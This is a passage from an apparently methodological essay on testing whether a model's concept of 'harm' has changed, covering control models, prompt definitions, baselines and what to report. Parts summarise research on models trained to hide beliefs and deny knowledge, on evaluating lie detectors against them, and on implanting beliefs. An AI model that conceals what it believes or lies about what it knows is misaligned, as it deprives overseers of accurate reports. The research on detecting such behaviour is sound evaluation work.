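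Suppose there are 20 copies of each kind, and the combination of three results from the worked example appears in three copies with the new definition, one with the new belief and four with the cautious policy. With equal priors, the probabilities of the three kinds are 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8. This calculation doesn't assume that the three results are independent, because it counts how often they occur together. But the probabilities are rough, since one more matching copy in any group would change them noticeably. A combination that appears in none of 20 copies could still have a probability of up to about 14%.

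The quickest way to give a model a new definition is to put it in the prompt, and current models seem to be good at using definitions given this way. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* reports that GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra rarely had trouble applying a definition they were given. Mamaev and colleagues tested three models with competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. For every model and concept, swapping one definition for another changed more labels on average than rewording a definition did. The average share of labels changed ranged from 2.9% to 61.0% for swapping and from 1.4% to 22.2% for rewording.

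In one example, nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models classified the picket as a protest under a 2021 definition but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes strikes. They all gave that exclusion as the reason, which is fairly good evidence that they used the definition.

The choice of cases matters as much as the definition. Swapping definitions of hate speech changed only 2.9% to 5.0% of labels on average, depending on the model, but the models labeled at most 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition. Similarly, a test of harm that used only clear cases, such as broken arms and friendly greetings, would show little difference between a narrow and a wide definition.

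Another pair of definitions tests how carefully a model applies them. One counted attempted assassinations, and the other was identical except that the target had to die. Anything that meets the stricter definition therefore also meets the looser one, but the models agreed in only 90% to 96% of cases. The narrow and wide senses of "harm" are related in the same way. A control model that classifies an event as harm in the narrow sense but not in the wide one has made a mistake, whatever its concept of harm is.

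A definition in the prompt may also affect a model that isn't supposed to use it. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models new meanings for familiar Mandarin words, such as "apple" for the word that normally means "programmer", and asked for English translations. The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations overall, and in 60% even when the prompt told them to ignore it. Rates for individual models ranged from 25% to 98%. A tester should therefore confirm that each control model has adopted the definition, and test the unchanged version in a separate conversation that doesn't include the definition.

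### Controls for side effects

Any training can change a model's answers, so the tester also needs copies trained on material that should make no difference. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions expressing one belief about the self, a sense of worth, and trained other copies on neutral replies to the same events. In the three models they compared this way, the neutral replies alone made the models choose answers expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. The reactions expressing the belief added only 5 to 17 points to that, so without the neutral copies, they would have greatly overestimated its effect.

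They also worked out in advance what different explanations predicted. If the models had only learned to associate certain wordings, their other answers should change in no particular direction. If the models had become more negative in general, all the negative beliefs should become more common. If they had acquired one belief, that belief should increase most. The trained belief did increase most for five of the six beliefs, but training on "unlovable" increased "worthless" more. Even a successful control can therefore change a belief closely related to its target.

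The tester can also run the same three tests on unrelated value terms, such as "elegant" and "well organized", to see whether a change is specific to one word. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a similar idea from psychology to AI benchmarks. Two measurements of the same concept should agree even when the methods differ, and should agree more closely than measurements of different concepts. If results for "harmful" and "elegant" agree closely whenever the question format is the same, the test may be measuring the format.

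A change in a model's labels needs explaining only if it is larger than the change from running the same prompts again. When Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same texts and prompts a second time, 5.0% of its labels for protests changed, as did 12.2% of its labels for assassinations. Rewording the definition of assassination had changed an average of 12.1% of labels, so it had no effect they could distinguish from chance, though the repeat covered only 182 labels. Swapping one definition of assassination for another changed an average of 48.6%, which chance doesn't explain.

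### Does training produce the intended change?

Using control models assumes that we know what changed in them. Smith and colleagues argue against this assumption for deception detectors, which researchers evaluate on models that are supposed to be lying. A model lies only if it believes something other than what it says. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so a model trained to say false things may have learned to say them automatically. Training on documents may implant a belief, but researchers have to check for it with the same methods they use for any other belief, and if those methods were reliable, they would have little need for the control.

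Similarly, a prompt meant to change only what a model says may also change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make it admit that it wasn't. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They suggest that the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself. Copies that a tester trains to call harsh reviews harmful out of caution might likewise come to believe that the reviews are harmful.

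A later survey supports the objection. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs. One model was trained to treat its user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender, but it still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

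Cooney and colleagues trained their own models and tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data. One task asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 relied on the belief in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Even a model that fully holds the belief wouldn't use it every time, because the tasks don't strictly require it.

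Checking controls can bias the results in favor of one test. When Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on these models, they discarded any answer whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. A judge model that read this reasoning then detected lies far better than the other methods, which they attribute partly to this selection. Similarly, if a tester discards every belief control whose verdict doesn't respond to evidence, the evidence test will look perfect. The check should therefore use something outside the three tests, such as the estimate of missed working days, and the tester should keep the discarded copies in the records.

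Some controls will still have the wrong label, but a tester can correct for this if the share is roughly known. Suppose evidence has no effect in 30% of the belief controls. Separate tasks suggest that 80% of these copies hold the belief and that the other 20% learned only a policy, for which the rate is 70%. If x is the rate among copies that hold the belief, then

0.30 = 0.80 × x + 0.20 × 0.70,

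so x = 0.20, the figure in the worked example. If only 60% hold the belief, x falls to about 0.03. The correction is only as good as the estimate of how many copies hold the belief, and the circularity returns at that point.

Using several kinds of control makes the circularity less serious. Prompts, fine-tuning on labeled cases and training on documents have different side effects, so a test that gives the same result for all the belief controls is unlikely to be responding to a quirk of one method. Such quirks are common. For example, Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the fact they had implanted, because the training documents tended to present it as surprising. Refining controls until they pass every check is also risky. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that its own criteria for realistic controls are only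 proxies, which researchers could satisfy without making the controls more realistic.

How much of the objection remains depends on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues take a practical view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having the belief predicts its behavior. On this view, if a control acts in every new task as if harsh reviews cause illness, it has that belief, and there is no further hidden state to verify. A philosopher who thinks belief requires a particular kind of inner representation will want evidence of that representation, which behavioral tests can't provide.

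### What to report

Mamaev and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a model to label texts report the definition and the prompt, along with how much the labels change when the definition changes and when only its wording does. They also recommend reporting how many texts the model couldn't classify and how the researchers counted them. With one definition of protest, a Gemma model labeled 9.1% of texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate, so the share of protests could be anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on how the indeterminate texts are counted.

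A report on a changed value term needs the same information and some more:

- **The comparison:** which two versions the tester compared, when, and what is known about the training or context between them.
- **The materials:** all the cases, inferences, evidence and paraphrases, with the exact wording of the prompts.
- **The results:** the scores of both versions on each test, including unclear answers, before any reduction to "shifted" or "unchanged".
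- **The baselines:** how much answers changed with repetition, rewording and unrelated training, and how far unrelated value terms moved.
- **The controls:** how the tester made and checked them, how each kind did on the three tests together, and which ones the tester discarded.
- **The interpretation:** the priors and likelihoods, the range of conclusions that other reasonable numbers would give, and whether the remaining doubt looks like a shortage of data, a mixture or the absence of a fact.

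For the worked example, the conclusion might read: "A changed answering policy is the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 0.6, but this figure ranges from 0.27 to 0.78 under other assumptions we consider reasonable. We have not yet tested graded cases, and the results could make a changed concept more likely."
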